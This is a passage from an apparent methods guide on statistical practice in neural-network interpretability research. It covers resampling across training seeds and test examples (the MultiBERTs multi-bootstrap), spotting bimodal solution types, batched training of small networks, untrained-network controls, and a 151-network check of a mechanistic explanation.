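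Results also depend on the examples used to test the networks. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed a method that accounts for both training runs and test examples. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT, each with new initial weights and a new data order, and released them so that others could check whether a finding about one copy holds for the training procedure in general.

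Their method, the multi-bootstrap, starts from a table with a row for each test example and a column for each run. Each cell contains that run's result on that example. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are in the test set, also with replacement.
3. Compute the score of every drawn run on the drawn examples, and average the scores over the runs.
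4. Repeat all of this, for instance 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates how far the original average may be from its true value, and the middle 95% give an approximate confidence interval. To compare two training methods, a researcher can compute the difference between their averages in each repetition. If the researcher expects the second method to score higher, the share of repetitions in which it scores lower serves as a p-value.

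When the second method modifies the networks produced by the first, each repetition of the resampling should use the same runs for both methods, because a network that scores high before the change will probably still score relatively high after it. If the two sets of networks are unrelated, the runs must be drawn separately for each set. If several small classifiers are trained on top of each BERT copy, their scores should first be averaged within that copy, because the classifiers are not new copies of BERT.

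Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly a system's choices for 60 occupations correlated with the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy varied little with the copy of BERT the system used (about 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Training each copy further on text with randomly swapped pronouns lowered the correlation by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

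Next, they compared these copies with 25 new ones trained on the altered text from the beginning. The average correlation was 0.256 for further training and 0.192 for training from the beginning. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The difference may therefore be due to chance, although it would look like strong evidence that starting early helps to anyone who treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest.

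In an interpretability study, each row could be a prompt and each cell the effect of removing a matched attention head. For a property that doesn't depend on test examples, such as the number of frequencies in the weights, only the runs need resampling. The same is true for similarities between runs, but the analysis must exclude comparisons between copies of the same run.

The method can't make up for too few runs. Its mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of runs and examples. With five runs, the standard deviation due to the choice of runs, calculated from the average variance estimate, is about 11% too low even in the simplest case. The method also can't produce a solution type that none of the five runs reached.

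### When the average describes no network

An average summarises the runs well if they cluster around it, but it may describe none of them if they fall into two solution types. Zhao and colleagues found several such cases by doing far more training runs than usual.

For one task, they trained 80 transformers per setting to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules fit every question in the training data, but they produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives a question that begins with "Doesn't".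 On such sentences, a network that follows the main-clause rule has 100% accuracy and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule has 0%.

With one mixture of training data, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some were at 0%. The three-layer networks follow neither rule consistently, and the six-layer networks almost always follow one of them. Averages alone would not show this difference if 70% of the six-layer networks had learned the correct rule and the rest the wrong one, because their average would also be 70%.

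For two types, the average is

average = q·s + (1 − q)·f,

where q is the share of successful runs, s their average score and f the average score of the failed ones. Suppose failed runs score 0. If a change of settings raises s from 80% to 90% but lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the average falls from 72% to 54%, even though the successful networks have become better.

Zhao and colleagues observed something similar on a counting task with 250 seeds at each network size. As they widened the networks, the average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, however, the average rose steadily, so the dip occurred because fewer runs succeeded. In Edelman and colleagues' sparse parity experiments, by contrast, extra width never clearly reduced the success rate.

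Training only one network per size can also mislead. On these tasks, one seed gave a sudden jump in ability at a particular size, while another gave a steady improvement. Someone who had trained only with the first seed might conclude that smaller networks can't learn the task. But across 200 seeds on an addition task, some networks succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became typical, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size.

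Plotting every run as a dot is the easiest way to notice two groups. Hartigan's dip test checks for them formally by measuring the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked distribution. Zhao and colleagues used it to confirm the split among the question-forming networks. After finding two groups, a researcher should report the share of runs in each, with an interval, and describe each group separately.

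Whether runs appear to form clusters can also depend on the measure. In one of their experiments with language models, the distribution of training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, while the loss on multiple-choice questions formed separate clusters. Runs that perform similarly can also differ internally, for example in the frequencies they use, so the plot should show the internal property that the claim is about.

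### Training many small networks at once

This many runs is practical for small networks. A graphics processor is mostly idle when it trains one tiny network, but it can train a thousand at once. The program stacks the networks' 23 × 512 tables of input weights into one 1,000 × 23 × 512 block and multiplies all the tables by their inputs in one operation. It then adds up the 1,000 losses. Each network's weights affect only its own loss, so its gradient is the same as if it had trained alone.

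The main network for addition modulo 23 in He and colleagues' study has 23,552 weights. A thousand copies have 23.6 million weights in total, less than a fifth as many as GPT-2 small, and take up about 94 megabytes at standard precision.

A few details can link networks that should be independent:

- Averaging the losses instead of adding them makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller, which changes the balance with weight decay.
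- Limiting the size of the gradient over the whole block lets one unstable network slow down all the others.
- Feeding every network the same batches gives them all the same data order. This is useful in a crossed design but a mistake if the runs are supposed to differ in both sources.

The processor may also split its sums differently for a block of networks than for a single network. Retraining one network alone from the same seed may therefore produce different final weights, so it is safer to save the initial and final weights of every run.

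Training time rises quickly with network size. Zhang and colleagues needed 5 to 20 minutes to train each SAE on artificial data, so 29 seeds take less than ten hours on one processor. Zhao and colleagues needed up to six hours for each network that learned addition, which is up to 1,200 hours for 200 seeds at a single size. Each copy of BERT took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, so 29 copies would occupy those chips for more than four months.

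### Changing the starting weights on purpose

Many runs can reveal that a feature tends to win when it starts out strong. To show that the initial strength causes the win, a researcher has to change that strength, as Ding and colleagues did with the frequencies in an embedding. The researcher copies an initialisation, strengthens one feature in the copy, keeps all the other weights and the data order the same, and trains both versions.

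One such pair is weak evidence, because changing any single weight in a sensitive network may lead to a different solution, so an irrelevant change might also have produced the feature. The experiment therefore needs many initialisations and a control in which the researcher changes each initialisation by the same amount in a random direction.

Only the pairs in which the outcome changed are evidence of the direction of the effect. Suppose that, over 40 initialisations, strengthening the feature made it appear in 14 networks that had lacked it and disappear from four that had learned it. If strengthening the feature had only reshuffled the outcomes, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The random changes should produce roughly as many gains as losses.

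Testing changes of several sizes, including one typical of the natural variation between seeds, shows whether the cause is strong enough to explain what happens in ordinary runs.

### The untrained network as a control

All the runs in a study may agree because of the architecture, the input data or the method of analysis, rather than anything the networks learned. A good way to check is to apply the same analysis to the networks before training. In modular addition, for example, the random initial weights of every neuron contain all 11 frequencies. A test with a very low threshold for counting a frequency as present would find all 11 in every untrained network and show perfect agreement between seeds.

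Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control for SAEs. They trained SAEs with different seeds on the activity of a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same recipe as for the trained model. Most latents in these SAEs were unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, whereas a large share were stable in the SAEs for the trained GPT-2. The SAE recipe and the matching rule were the same in both cases, so they can't fully explain the agreement between seeds on the trained model.

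The usual test of interpretability, which scores a language model's descriptions of the latents, separated the two models less reliably. SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still score highly, because text itself has patterns, and a latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe even if GPT-2 has learned nothing about it.

The control only rules out explanations that would apply equally to an untrained network, so a latent that passes it may still be a stable mixture of features.

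When comparing whole trained networks, the researcher should also compare several untrained ones in the same way. If two untrained networks already have a similarity of 0.6, a similarity of 0.65 after training is weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

### One interpretation checked on 151 networks

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) followed much of this procedure. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They analysed one network in detail and concluded that it attends far more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. They then turned each part of this explanation into a measurement and applied it to all 151 networks.

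If the explanation is right, attention should depend almost entirely on the size of a number. In the table of attention scores, one simple pattern was on average 620 times as strong as the next (standard deviation 130). Increasing a number by 1 raised its score by 1.236 ± 0.056, or about 3.4 times as much attention. Removing the position-dependent part of the attention left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.9%.

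The measurements also showed that the copying worked reliably only for numbers above about 6.6 ± 1.2. This rarely matters, because all four numbers are below 7 in only about one input in 7,000.

Gross and colleagues also used the explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy, calculated from its weights. Testing all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A proof that used part of the explanation took about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it guaranteed still averaged 95.3% across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. If the explanation had been badly wrong for some seeds, the guaranteed accuracy for those networks would have been much lower. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation guaranteed about 70% or less, partly because they had to assume the worst case for everything it left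 out.

The study is convincing because the explanation came from one network and the other 150 could have contradicted it. If none of the 151 runs is an exception, exceptions make up at most about 2% of runs, with 95% confidence. Gross and colleagues say that all their networks behaved similarly, but the lowest value among the 151 would have shown this more directly than the mean and standard deviation. A few networks could lack the dominant attention pattern and the standard deviation could still be 130. The task may also have only one natural solution for this architecture, which would make agreement easier to obtain than in modular addition.

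A report on a study of many seeds should include the result of every run, preferably in a plot or a data file. It should also state what each seed controlled, how many runs failed, how the researcher sorted runs into types, and whether the researcher chose that sorting rule before seeing the results. If the researcher developed an explanation using some of the runs and tested it on the rest, the report should give the test results separately.

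### When only one large model exists

Most large models have been trained only once, and few researchers could pay for a second run. Trott discusses this objection and concedes that the available models are also not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. He replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can still use open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

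A researcher with one large model can start by repeating every step except training the model. Using new seeds for the SAE, trying new prompts and repeating the circuit search shows how much of a result comes from the analysis. It doesn't show what the model would have learned from a different training seed, so the researcher should make the claim only about that model, not about all models like it.

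The next option is to test the same claim on smaller models that have been trained with several seeds. If the claim holds in 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, it is more plausible for a larger model, but larger models may have features that small ones lack. A trend across several sizes, each trained with several seeds, is better evidence than a result from one small size.

Zhao and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than full retraining. In language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, 80 such restarts of the smaller model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other reached at least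 the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model learned the format in every run. This method tests how the replaced layers develop, but it can't show whether features in the lower layers depend on the original seed, because all 80 restarts begin with the same lower layers.

Researchers can also compare a single model with a family of similar ones. Sellam and colleagues did this with the original BERT, which scored within the range of their 25 copies on most tasks. It did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse on a set of reading questions. If the original came from exactly the same procedure, it would have a 2 in 26 chance of being the highest or lowest on any given task, so over ten tasks we should expect nearly one such result by luck. The team's training recipe also differed slightly from the original's, and we can't tell from a single copy of the original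 whether luck or the recipe explains the results.
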